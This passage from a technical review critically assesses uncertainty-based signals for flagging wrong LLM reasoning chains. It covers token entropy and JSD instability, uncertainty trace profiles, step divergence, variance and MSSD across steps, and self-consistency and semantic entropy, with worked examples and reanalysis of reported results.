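Entropy alone does nearly as well as the full signal, and JSD alone is close to chance. Adding JSD to entropy raises the AUROC by only 0.007 over the whole chain. With about 37 right answers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the combined score runs from 0.553 to 0.756.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues shuffled the predictions within each chain and recomputed the signal, so that JSD compared predictions from unrelated positions. If abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens carried much information, shuffling should have removed it, but the AUROC fell only from 0.657 to 0.652.

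They report that the maximum JSD was nearly the same in every chain. They attribute this to neighbouring lists of 50 tokens often having little overlap, which pushes the JSD towards its upper limit. This may contribute, but the three-token example suggests that using the full vocabulary would cause the same problem. Almost any chain contains two neighbouring words to which the model gave very high probability, and one such pair is enough to bring the maximum JSD close to ln 2.

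The equal weights also favour entropy. JSD can't exceed 0.69, while the entropy of 50 tokens can reach ln 50, or 3.91.

In practice, Chen and colleagues' instability signal is close to a maximum-entropy score, at least for this model. Their test therefore doesn't support their claim that the signal is not a confidence score. They argue that two chains with similar average entropy can differ greatly in instability, but the test doesn't include average entropy, so it doesn't show whether a spike predicts failure better than generally high uncertainty.

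They also try to connect JSD with the movement of hidden states. A model converts each hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If z is the vector of logits, shifted so that they average zero, Chen and colleagues prove that

JSD(pₜ, pₜ₋₁) ≥ (κ²/8) ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖².

Here κ measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits in the least responsive direction. A large change in the logits must therefore produce at least some JSD, but the guaranteed amount is tiny. κ can't exceed 1 divided by the vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models. Even if every logit changed by 10, the theorem would guarantee a JSD of only about 0.0001. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become loose, and they don't use it to set thresholds.

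### The reversal on ReClor

On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions about logical arguments, the instability score had an AUROC of 0.054. Wrong answers nearly always scored lower than right ones, so treating a high score as a warning would have flagged the right answers. Llama 3.2 1B got only about 8 of the 300 questions right, but even with so few right answers, 0.054 is more than four standard errors below 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

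Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to "stable but wrong" errors, in which the model reaches a wrong answer with little uncertainty. Chain B of the apple problem could be an example. If the model confidently takes a quarter of 48 to be 14, its entropy stays low throughout.

The 2.7% accuracy in this test suggests another explanation for the reversal, since guessing among ReClor's four options would give about 25%. The grader looked for a match in the first line of the output and probably rejected many correct choices because of how the model had written them. The reversal may therefore reflect which outputs the grader accepted rather than which contained good reasoning. It doesn't establish that confident errors are especially common on logical questions, although such errors do limit any score based on uncertainty.

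### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues also argue that the timing of a peak matters. An early peak leaves the model time to settle on a good solution, which they call corrective instability, whereas a late peak leaves too little. To test this, they ran Llama 3.2 1B on 100 GSM8K problems, this time using the full vocabulary, and grouped the chains by where Iₜ peaked.

| Position of the peak | Chains | Right answers |
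|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

The late group contains only 14 chains, of which 2 were right. Fisher's exact test comparing the early and late groups gives p ≈ 0.04. The groups stayed in the same order when Chen and colleagues moved the boundaries, but this check used the same 100 chains.

They also looked for the highest peak within the first 50 tokens, to check that late peaks weren't linked to lower accuracy simply because little of the chain remained. Accuracy was 54% when this peak came in the first quarter of the window, 47% in the second quarter and 28% in the second half. The late group has 53 chains, many more than in the first test. But a peak at token 30 of a 128-token chain counts as late in this test and early in the first one. If nearly 100 tokens remain after the peak, a lack of remaining tokens can't explain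 the lower accuracy.

The paper's theorem about late corrections doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that a correction with too few tokens left rarely succeeds, and then concludes that late corrections are unlikely to produce a right answer.

A simpler explanation is that early peaks often come from the opening words of a solution, which can vary a lot without affecting the mathematics. If the chain's highest peak is at the beginning, the model was less uncertain during the calculations that followed. The timing result would then be another sign that low uncertainty goes with right answers.

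Chen and colleagues also compared right and wrong chains at the peak, pooling 900 chains from three sampling settings. The gap in log probability between the two most likely tokens shrank by 1.82 in right chains and 1.05 in wrong ones. They interpret this as decisive revision in the right chains and chaotic switching in the wrong ones. The evidence for chaotic switching is weak, because turnover among the ten most likely tokens was 84% in wrong chains and 82% in right ones.

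Early instability doesn't look harmless on every measure. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) scores each step by an internal estimate of how deeply the model is thinking, rather than by token probabilities. In the case it examines, the score fluctuates strongly in the hallucinated chain, especially in the early steps. This score and entropy measure different things, so both findings can be true, but neither supports a general rule that early instability is safe.

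### Uncertainty as a time series

A maximum discards almost everything about how uncertainty develops. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, keep more of this information. At every token they compute three measures:

- The entropy of the prediction.
- The value p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This is highest at p = 0.5, so a token chosen at 0.15 gets the same score as one chosen at 0.85.
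- The squared length of the gradient of that probability with respect to the model's parameters. This estimates how much the probability would vary if the parameters were slightly different, which the authors treat as uncertainty due to limited training data.

They compute all three for the next token and again for the model's final answer, which gives six series per chain. They summarize each series with five numbers: three averages (over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter), the slope of a straight line fitted to the series, and r², the share of the variation that the line explains. They call these 30 numbers an uncertainty trace profile.

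Two invented series of eight entropies show how the slope and r² can differ.

| Series | Early mean | Middle mean | Late mean | Slope per token | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6, then 0.2 six times | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.55 |
| 0.50, falling by 0.04 at each token | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 1.00 |

The first series falls more steeply overall, but a straight line fits it poorly because nearly all the fall comes at the start. According to the paper's abstract, correct chains are more like this series, declining more steeply and less linearly than incorrect chains.

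The detailed results support only part of that description. In nearly all the series, uncertainty fell less in wrong chains, which fits the claim about steepness. The exception is the gradient measure for the next token, where the difference reversed in the two reasoning models. Right chains were more linear than wrong ones in Llama 3.1, but the reverse was true in the reasoning models. The paper's discussion contradicts both this analysis and the abstract by associating a steeper slope with wrong chains.

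Grünefeld and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the profiles to predict whether an answer was right, and tested it with five-fold cross-validation. They used GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems with unusual words. The table compares the full profile with the five numbers for next-token entropy alone.

| Model | GSM8K: full profile | GSM8K: entropy only | ProntoQA: full profile | ProntoQA: entropy only |
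|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The best result on GSM8K was 0.807, for Qwen2.5. On ProntoQA, results for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 were close to chance. ProntoQA problems have true-or-false answers, so small models may often have guessed correctly, which no measure of the chain can predict.

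For the Llama models and the DeepSeek model, the full profile was clearly better than entropy on GSM8K. Much of the improvement probably comes from the gradient measure, which on its own scored 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74 for these models. But computing it takes a backward pass at every token, which requires the model's weights. The series for the final answer can be computed only after the chain is finished, because they depend on the answer.

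On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues' untrained maximum scored 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The trained entropy profile scored 0.72, 0.68 and 0.79. The comparison is rough because Grünefeld and colleagues allowed much longer chains and dropped those that never reached an answer. Even so, the profile's advantage is small for the two Llama models.

It also isn't clear how much of the profile's success comes from its shape. For most of the measures, uncertainty was higher in wrong chains at the beginning, middle and end, so the averages alone help distinguish wrong chains from correct ones. Grünefeld and colleagues report that the regression gave more weight to slope and linearity as the chains grew longer. But weights are a poor guide to what a feature adds when features overlap, and slope overlaps heavily with the early and late averages. If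 uncertainty changes in a perfectly linear way, those two averages and the number of tokens fully determine the slope. Training a regression on the averages alone would be a better test of how much the shape adds.

#### Predicting before the end

Grünefeld and colleagues also reached an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. They suggest that a system could use this to abandon a bad chain early and try again. The first 300 tokens could be an early part of a long chain from a reasoning model, but they may be most of an ordinary model's solution on GSM8K. Cochran's estimate of 12,000 tokens for forty full chains averages 300 tokens per chain. The 0.801 is also very close to the 0.807 for full chains from Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, so the two figures may well come from nearly the same text.

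#### Finding the error from a peak

In one example, Qwen3 has to determine how much more likely one outcome of a die is than another. It correctly finds probabilities of 50% and 25%, and it considers both their difference and their ratio. The expected answer is the difference, 25%, but in the wrong chain the model chooses the ratio and answers 200%. Its uncertainty rises to about 2.4 times the surrounding average when it chooses the ratio.

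The peak is at the mistake, but it would be hard to find without knowing where the mistake is. The correct chain also has a peak where the model commits to the difference, and both chains have many other peaks. The largest are at the opening of the chain and at the "Final Answer" heading, both unrelated to the mistake. A score that uses only the highest peak could easily select one of these.

Choosing a threshold is also difficult. Alvarez and Baheri write that token-level entropy is not calibrated for multi-step reasoning, meaning a given value doesn't correspond to a known chance of error. Grünefeld and colleagues rescale every measure within each model before comparing chains, partly because many irrelevant, unlikely tokens can dominate the scale of entropy. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be useless for another.

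### Comparing whole steps

Neighbouring tokens usually differ because text moves from one word to the next. A comparison between whole reasoning steps could avoid this problem. Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *EvalQReason*, average the model's predictions over all the tokens in a step, which gives one probability distribution per step. They then compute two kinds of score:

- Consecutive Step Divergence is the difference between a step's distribution and that of the next step.
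- Step-to-Final Convergence is the difference between a step's distribution and that of the final step.

They measure these differences in five ways, including JSD, cosine similarity and change in entropy. Their preferred measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

KL divergence has no upper limit and becomes infinite if Q assigns zero probability to a token that has a nonzero probability under P. To prevent infinite values, Freja and colleagues add 0.0000001 to every probability.

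They interpret low divergence between steps as smooth progress and high divergence as possible drift or contradiction. The averaging makes this doubtful. When a model is confident, its average prediction over a step is roughly a list of the words in that step. The divergence then measures how many words the next step repeats. Suppose each word is one token and the model is completely sure of all of them. Starting from "So 36 apples remain", the divergences are:

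| Next step | JSD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| So 38 apples remain. | 0.17 | 3.7 |
| Each bag holds 2 apples. | 0.54 | 11.1 |

The contradiction produces about a third as much divergence as a harmless change of subject. Distances between text embeddings have the same problem. Real predictions are less certain, but the published values are similar. On the easier problems from the AIME contest, KL divergence was about 4 to 6 in correct chains and 6 to 10 in wrong ones. The wrong chains could have higher values because they change subject or wording more often, rather than because they contain more contradictions.

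#### How well the step scores predict answers

Freja and colleagues trained classifiers on the scores to predict whether the answer is right. On MATH-500, with chains from the 7-billion-parameter model Mathstral, the consecutive-step scores gave an AUROC of up to 0.82 with standard classifiers and 0.90 with a neural network. No classifier using these scores exceeded 0.68 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where right and wrong chains followed almost identical paths.

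The headline result is an AUROC of 0.97 on AIME, with chains from Qwen2.5 7B. Only 33 of these chains were right, and only some of those were in the test set. The published accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 scores for all three neural networks are consistent with a test set of 24 chains, 3 of them right. Such a test set has only 63 pairs of one right and one wrong chain, and ranking 61 of them correctly gives 0.97. Replacing one right chain with another could change the result substantially. The MATH-500 figure is more reliable, but if that test set was also a tenth of the data, it contained only about 48 chains.

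The neural networks also processed the scores in sequence, so they could learn from the number of steps. Because longer mathematical chains were correct less often, length alone may explain part of the result.

Comparing each step with the final one at first seemed less useful. The divergence fell steadily in both right and wrong chains, because every chain approached its own final step. With neural networks, however, this comparison sometimes did better than comparing consecutive steps. For Mathstral on AIME, it reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.88, though that test set was probably just as small.

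Freja and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones without any training. Computing the divergences requires no training, but the classifiers learn from chains labelled as right or wrong. The comparison also mixes two tasks, so it doesn't establish which method is better at either. Their F1 of 88.0 is for predicting whether a final answer is right, while the ProcessBench figures beside it, 62.6 and 78.7, are for finding the first wrong step in a solution.

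### The worst fall between steps

*Mind the Gap*, a paper at ICML 2026, tries to find the point where a chain fails. It treats each step as having some amount of local evidence in its favour, which its summary for general readers describes as the model's internal confidence. An "Evidence Drop" is a sudden fall in this support. If cₜ is the support for step t, the worst fall in a chain is

max (cₜ₋₁ − cₜ), taken over all neighbouring steps.

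The step after the worst fall is the suspected error. The method needs no training, and the paper reports that it consistently outperforms scores that average uncertainty across the whole chain. The paper tests this on GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench by letting the system decline to answer when the score is bad and measuring its accuracy on the questions it answers.

Three invented chains show what the worst fall adds to an average, and what it leaves out.

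| Support for each step | Average | Worst fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average can't distinguish the first two chains, although the first contains a weak step. The worst fall identifies that step, but the third chain gets a perfect score on this measure even though the model's confidence was low throughout. Within-chain variance would also miss the third chain, because its scores don't vary.

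This is a concern because uncertainty was high throughout many of the wrong chains that Grünefeld and colleagues studied. In Chen and colleagues' test, changes in entropy also predicted failure less well (AUROC 0.563) than the level of entropy did (0.650). That test compared tokens and treated rises and falls the same, so falls in confidence between whole steps might still predict failure better. A score could also combine the worst fall with the average.

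*Mind the Gap* aims to improve on averages for chains that are hard but correct and chains that are easy but wrong, though its method could still fail on both. A model that moves from simple arithmetic to a difficult step may become less confident and still get the step right, which would produce a false alarm. In chain B, the error is in the first step, so there is no earlier step for the confidence to fall from.

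## What variance across steps can and cannot detect

The average, the slope and the worst fall are all ways of reducing a chain's step scores to one number. Variance is another. For a chain of N steps with scores x₁ to x_N and an average of μ, it is

Var = [(x₁ − μ)² + (x₂ − μ)² + … + (x_N − μ)²] / N.

A chain has a high variance when many of its scores lie far from its own average. That sounds like drift, but the formula takes no account of which score came first. The mean squared successive difference (MSSD) does, because it compares each score with the one before it:

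MSSD = average of (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)², taken over i from 2 to N.

The table applies both formulas to six invented chains, next to some simpler summaries. Each score is the model's uncertainty at one step.

| Chain | Scores | Mean | Maximum | Slope | Variance | MSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Steady rise | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | +0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
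| Zigzag | 0.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.0 | +0.06 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| One odd step | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Unsure throughout | 0.6 five times | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure throughout | 0.2 five times | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Order and direction

The first three chains contain the same five numbers, so they have the same variance. The MSSD separates the zigzag from the other two. Its average over all possible orders of these numbers is 0.20, so the steady chains are much smoother than a random order and the zigzag is rougher.

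Neither measure distinguishes the steady fall from the steady rise, because squaring removes the sign of a change. The variance can be the same whether a model starts using the right method halfway through a chain or stops using it there.

This is a practical problem because uncertainty often falls in chains that reach right answers. *ERR+* (2026) measures token entropy in several reasoning models on mathematics problems and finds sharper falls in correct chains than in incorrect ones. In its example of an incorrect chain, the entropy stays high throughout. The fall raises the variance of a correct chain, while an incorrect chain whose entropy stays at the same high level has almost none. A user who treats high variance as a warning would then distrust the correct chain.

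### One error in a long chain

If a share f of the steps have scores that differ by d from all the others, the variance is f(1 − f)d². A single step that scores 0.8 below the rest therefore gives a variance of 0.102 in a chain of 5 steps but only 0.0125 in a chain of 50. Random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.11 would produce about the same variance as the odd step in the longer chain. The MSSD also falls, from 0.32 to 0.026, if the odd step is neither first nor last, but the largest jump is 0.8 in both chains.

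The variance caused by a lasting change doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer. If the model starts making errors halfway through and the scores in the second half all differ by 0.8 from those in the first, the variance is 0.16, whether the chain has 50 steps or 500.

### Chains that are wrong throughout

Chain B is wrong from its first line, but if the model was equally sure of every step, the variance is zero. The variance is also zero for a chain in which the model was equally unsure of every step. The means of these two chains differ, but chain B looks like the last row of the table, which is the best possible result on every summary except the slope. Chen and colleagues also use confident errors of this kind to explain why their maximum-based signal reversed on ReClor.

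### Step boundaries and short chains

Dividing a chain into fewer, longer steps averages the scores of the steps that are merged, which can hide wavering while leaving a gradual trend almost intact. For example, the scores 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.10. If the steps are equally long and are merged in pairs, both new steps score 0.6 and the variance falls to zero. For a steady decline of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the same merging lowers the variance only from 0.05 to 0.04.

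Short chains also give imprecise estimates of variance. If the scores for a chain's N steps were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate would be √(2/(N − 1)) times the true variance. Cochran's median chain from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 7 steps under one way of splitting the text and 25 under another, which would mean standard errors of 58% and 29%. Dividing by N instead of N − 1 also makes the estimate too low on average, by 20% at 5 steps and 2% at 50, so longer chains look slightly more variable even if they differ only in length.

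### Tests of information density

The most direct tests of variance are based on the uniform information density hypothesis from linguistics, which is that speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading the listener. The information in a word is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. If the listener's effort grows with the square of the surprisal, two words with surprisals of 2 each require 8 units of effort, while two with surprisals of 1 and 3 require 10, although both pairs carry the same total information.

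Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked whether good reasoning chains are also even. As in the test described earlier, they picked the chains with the highest and lowest variance in step entropy from five per question, here using Qwen3-8B and three random seeds. Converted from accuracies to counts, the results were:

| Benchmark | Picks of each kind | Right, highest variance | Right, lowest variance |
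|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90 | 65 | 58 |
| HMMT 2025 (another mathematics contest) | 90 | 41 | 39 |
| Minerva Math | 816 | 279 | 263 |

The uneven chains did better, contrary to the hypothesis. The high-variance picks were ahead in eight of the nine combinations of seed and benchmark and tied in the other, but the gaps are small, and the contests have only 30 questions each. Gwak and colleagues report gains of 4.9 points on AIME and 1.6 on Minerva Math over their best baseline, a confidence score called Self-Certainty, but those are the gains over the average chain. The gains over Self-Certainty were 3.3 and 1.0 points, and Self-Certainty did better on HMMT.

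Other measures of unevenness gave different results. With the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, the more even picks did slightly better on AIME and Minerva Math and equally well on HMMT. With a third measure, Shannon evenness, the even picks did better on AIME and the uneven ones did better on HMMT. If unevenness itself were a sign of good reasoning, the three measures should mostly agree.

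#### More models and more subjects

The fuller paper by Gwak and colleagues, whose sensitivity to step boundaries came up earlier, reports the same test on Qwen3-8B with the same seeds and sampling settings. The gap in favour of high variance was now 4 points on AIME and 6 on HMMT, and on Minerva Math it had reversed by 1 point. The paper adds a fourth benchmark, the BRUMO contest, and two distilled DeepSeek models. It also tests the count of unusually large jumps between neighbouring steps. These are the average accuracies over the four benchmarks:

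| Model | All chains | Highest variance | Lowest variance | Fewest jumps | Most jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 37% | 43% | 30% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 29% | 28% | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 50% |

Nearly all of the effect of variance comes from one model. High-variance chains were more accurate than low-variance chains in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and less accurate in five. The paper reports a similar trend for the Llama-based model and names HMMT as a benchmark where high variance helped, but on HMMT that model's high-variance picks were right 18% of the time and its low-variance picks 27%. The jump count is more consistent, since chains with few jumps were more accurate in ten combinations and tied in two.

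Variance did better outside mathematics. The high-variance picks were ahead by 3 to 16 points for both distilled models on GPQA-Diamond and two sets of questions from the American law-school admission test. One of these was the Llama-based model, for which variance had failed on most of the mathematics. The positive result therefore needs an explanation, but it isn't reliable enough to use on a new model without checking.

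Low variance may be more useful for rejecting chains than high variance is for choosing them. Gwak and colleagues sampled 3, 5 or 10 chains per question with Qwen3-8B on AIME. A larger pool is more likely to include chains with extreme variance, but the highest-variance chain was right 70% of the time at every pool size. The accuracy of the lowest-variance chain fell from 70% to 66% and then 63% as the pool grew.

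#### What the rescaling changes

Both papers rescale the scores within each chain before computing the variance, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A chain whose entropy varies between 0.50 and 0.51 therefore gets the same variance as one whose entropy varies between 0 and 5 in the same pattern. If the scores in a chain are all equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

The rescaling also makes an isolated spike lower the variance, because the spike sets the top of the scale and squeezes all the other steps together near the bottom. In a chain of 50 steps, the rescaled variance is:

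- 0.02 with one spike and 49 equal steps
- 0.09 with a steady fall
- 0.25 with 25 high steps followed by 25 low ones

This may explain much of the paper's main finding, that good chains are smooth from step to step but uneven overall. Gwak and colleagues found that the average entropy of correct AIME chains fluctuates early, stabilizes, then decays towards zero, while that of incorrect chains stays flat and noisy with occasional spikes. A chain with a few isolated spikes has a low rescaled variance and a high jump count, so the two measures may partly detect the same spikes.

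These measures also favor short chains. If the scores were normally distributed noise, the rescaled variance would be about 0.10 for a chain of 10 steps but only 0.04 for one of 100, because a longer chain is more likely to contain an extreme value. Longer chains also have more chances to contain a large jump. The baselines are all measures of confidence or entropy, so they don't show whether picking the shortest chain would have worked as well.

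A low jump count doesn't guarantee a smooth chain either, because the count includes only jumps that are unusual for the chain. If a chain alternates between 0 and 1 at every step, all its jumps are equally large, so none are counted. Its MSSD would still be the highest possible.

#### Changing the prompt

Gwak and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to explain its reasoning to a listener. It raised the variance by about 6% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for the Qwen-based distilled model, and reduced the jump count by about 29% and 18%, respectively. Higher variance and fewer jumps had both been associated with correct answers, but accuracy on AIME fell by 4 points for each model, from 67% to 63% and from 41% to 37%.

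The 4-point fall amounts to only about four of the 90 chains (three for each of 30 questions), so it may be noise. But there is no sign of an improvement. A prompt can change both scores without improving the reasoning, so the variances of chains written under different prompts aren't comparable.

### Tests of entropy trajectories

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) scores each step by the entropy of the answers from five short continuations, which is the method Cochran reran. It compares summaries that depend on the order of these scores with summaries of their size.

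A chain counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, 69% of the monotone chains reached the right answer, compared with 47% of the others. Zhao then ran both full benchmarks and counted the rises in each chain.

| Rises in the chain | GSM8K: chains | GSM8K: right | MATH-500: chains | MATH-500: right |
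|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

In the pilot, two measures of how much entropy changed had almost no correlation with correctness. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last had a rank correlation of −0.06. Among chains with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise had a correlation of −0.02. Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy trajectory matters but its magnitude doesn't.

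Neither Zhao nor Cochran reports a result for variance, so this is not a null result for variance. It is still relevant because variance also measures size. When entropy falls steadily over N steps, its variance equals the square of the total fall multiplied by (N + 1)/(12(N − 1)). If the total fall carried no information about correctness, the variance of such chains would carry very little.

There is reason to doubt the pilot, however, because the model got only 63% of the 300 problems right, compared with 89.5% of the full GSM8K test set they came from. Chance would rarely put a random sample of that size more than 4 points off, so something else about the run must have been different. Zhao measured the correlation for the total fall only in this run.

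Cochran's preregistered rerun covered four models on both complete benchmarks. The total fall again had almost no correlation with correctness for Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K (−0.02 and +0.03). In the other six combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation ranged from +0.13 to +0.46, so larger falls tended to accompany correct answers. Variance doesn't distinguish a fall from a rise, so it would have lost part of that information.

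The result for the largest rise held up better. The size of the largest rise had a correlation with correctness between −0.14 and +0.03, while the number of rises had one between −0.11 and −0.34 in all eight combinations. This comparison somewhat favours the number of rises, because its correlations include chains without any rises and the correlations for size exclude them. But in the table above, accuracy keeps falling from one rise to two and from two to three or more, so the number of rises is also informative among chains that have at least one.

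The strictest version of the shape measure, a yes-or-no flag for whether a chain has any rise, is of little use on long chains. For a distilled DeepSeek model, only 17 of 1,319 chains on GSM8K and 3 of 500 on MATH-500 had no rise, so the flag gave almost no information about the rest. The number of rises still predicted correctness.

Zhao's tolerance check is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Zhao reports that the pilot result is identical for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10. But when all five samples give an answer, their entropy can take only seven values, and the closest two are 0.105 apart, so no tolerance in that range could have changed which of those chains counted as monotone. Cochran makes much the same point and recommends varying the number of samples instead.

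In seven of the eight combinations Cochran ran, the simplest summary, entropy at the last step, ranked chains better by AUROC than the number of times entropy rose. Part of that lead comes from grading the same five samples used to compute the entropy, as noted earlier. The result still suggests that the final level of uncertainty matters more than how it changed along the way, and variance doesn't measure that final level. Cochran kept the entropy trajectories, so adding variance to the comparison would take little work.

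### Which summary fits which failure

| What happens in the chain | Summary that registers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The scores move to a new level and stay there | Variance, plus the slope for direction | Doesn't distinguish a gradual change from wavering |
| One step is out of line | Largest jump or worst fall | More false alarms in longer chains |
| The model keeps wavering | Number of rises, or MSSD | The number tends to grow with length |
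| Confidence is followed by renewed doubt | Rises that come after a fall | Needs a threshold |
| The uncertainty never resolves | Mean, or the score at the last step | Flags hard questions that the model gets right |
| The model is confident and wrong throughout | None of these | Needs a check of the content |

Variance suits only the first of these patterns well, and even there it needs the slope, or the early and late averages that Grünefeld and colleagues use, to show whether the model became more or less certain. *EDIS* (2026) describes a score that can target the fourth pattern. The score counts the places where token entropy climbs well above its lowest value so far, and separately counts sustained rises over consecutive tokens. Reversing the order of the tokens would change both counts but not the variance.

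The recommendation to use a maximum to detect a single bad step rests mostly on arithmetic, since a maximum doesn't dilute the step. In Zhao and Cochran's runs, the size of the largest rise predicted very little about whether the final answer was right. A large rise could still help locate an error, if the error affects the scores.

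## Variation between repeated chains on the same question

The best-known results linking inconsistency to hallucination come from experiments in which researchers ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Variation between the steps of a chain can be measured from a single chain, and these results provide little evidence about it, because either kind of variation can be high while the other is low.

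### The law of total variance

Suppose a researcher samples several chains for one question and scores every step. Pick a chain C at random, then a step from it, and call the step's score X. The law of total variance is

Var(X) = E[Var(X | C)] + Var(E[X | C]).

E[Var(X | C)] is the average variance within a chain, and Var(E[X | C]) is the variance between chains, calculated from their mean scores. Three invented pairs of chains show how the total variance can split between these two terms.

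| Scores in one chain | Scores in the other | Average within-chain variance | Variance of the chain means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The top two pairs have the same total variance. The chains in the top pair differ from each other more than those in any other pair in the table, but neither chain varies internally, so measuring only the variance within each chain would miss this difference.

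Each chain produces one final answer, so final answers can vary only between chains. The best-known methods measure this variation.

### Self-consistency voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Sample several chains for the same question at a temperature above 0.
2. Take the final answer from each chain and ignore the rest of the text.
3. Return the most common answer.

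When the final answer is chosen by a vote across chains, the share of chains that agree with it can also serve as a confidence score. Joshi and colleagues report that voting greatly improved accuracy on GSM8K.

Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote over five independent chains is right 68% of the time. If the model picks it only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single chain. When there are many different wrong answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes.

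### Semantic entropy

Voting works best on answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, extends the comparison to answers written as sentences. The procedure, which Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Nature* in 2024, has three stages:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if an NLI model judges that each entails the other.
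3. Compute the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose five answers to the apple problem are "23", "It fills 23 bags", "Twenty-three bags", "24" and "22". All five strings are different, so their entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. Grouping them by meaning gives three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and an entropy of 0.95. If all five answers were "22", the entropy would be 0.

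This example counts each answer equally. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, so it also needs token probabilities.

The method assumes that a model with no settled answer will tend to invent a different one each time. Asked three times for the year of a treaty, a model that has learned the date will usually repeat it, while one that is guessing may give three different years.

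### Why the results don't carry over to steps

Repeated samples can't influence each other. If four samples out of five give the same year, the model reached that year four separate times. But within one chain, the model writes each step with all the earlier ones in its context, so once it has guessed a year, it can repeat the guess for the rest of the chain.

Chains can disagree with each other even when none of them contradicts itself. Suppose a model calculates a quarter of 48 as 12, 14 and 16 in three attempts. If each chain keeps to its own figure, the answers are 23, 22 and 21 bags. Conversely, a model that always writes "38 apples remain" and then corrects it, as in chain C, will contradict itself in every chain but answer 23 every time.

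Five answers to one question should all mean the same thing, so any difference in meaning between them is informative. Five steps of one solution are supposed to differ because they cover different parts of the problem, and their scores can vary because some parts are harder or use less common words.

### RACE

A detector called RACE allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of signal. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed it to check factual answers from reasoning models. It takes a main answer, generated without random sampling, and five further attempts at the same question. A small language model condenses each chain to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE then adds up four scores:

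- Consistency between chains is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the steps of the main chain contradict the sampled chains. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
- Answer uncertainty is a refined form of semantic entropy, called SINdex, which uses text embeddings to group the answers.
- Fit of reasoning to answers is how uncertain the condensing model is when it predicts the sampled answers from the main chain.
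- Coherence within the chain is the share of named entities in the full main chain that are missing from its condensed version.

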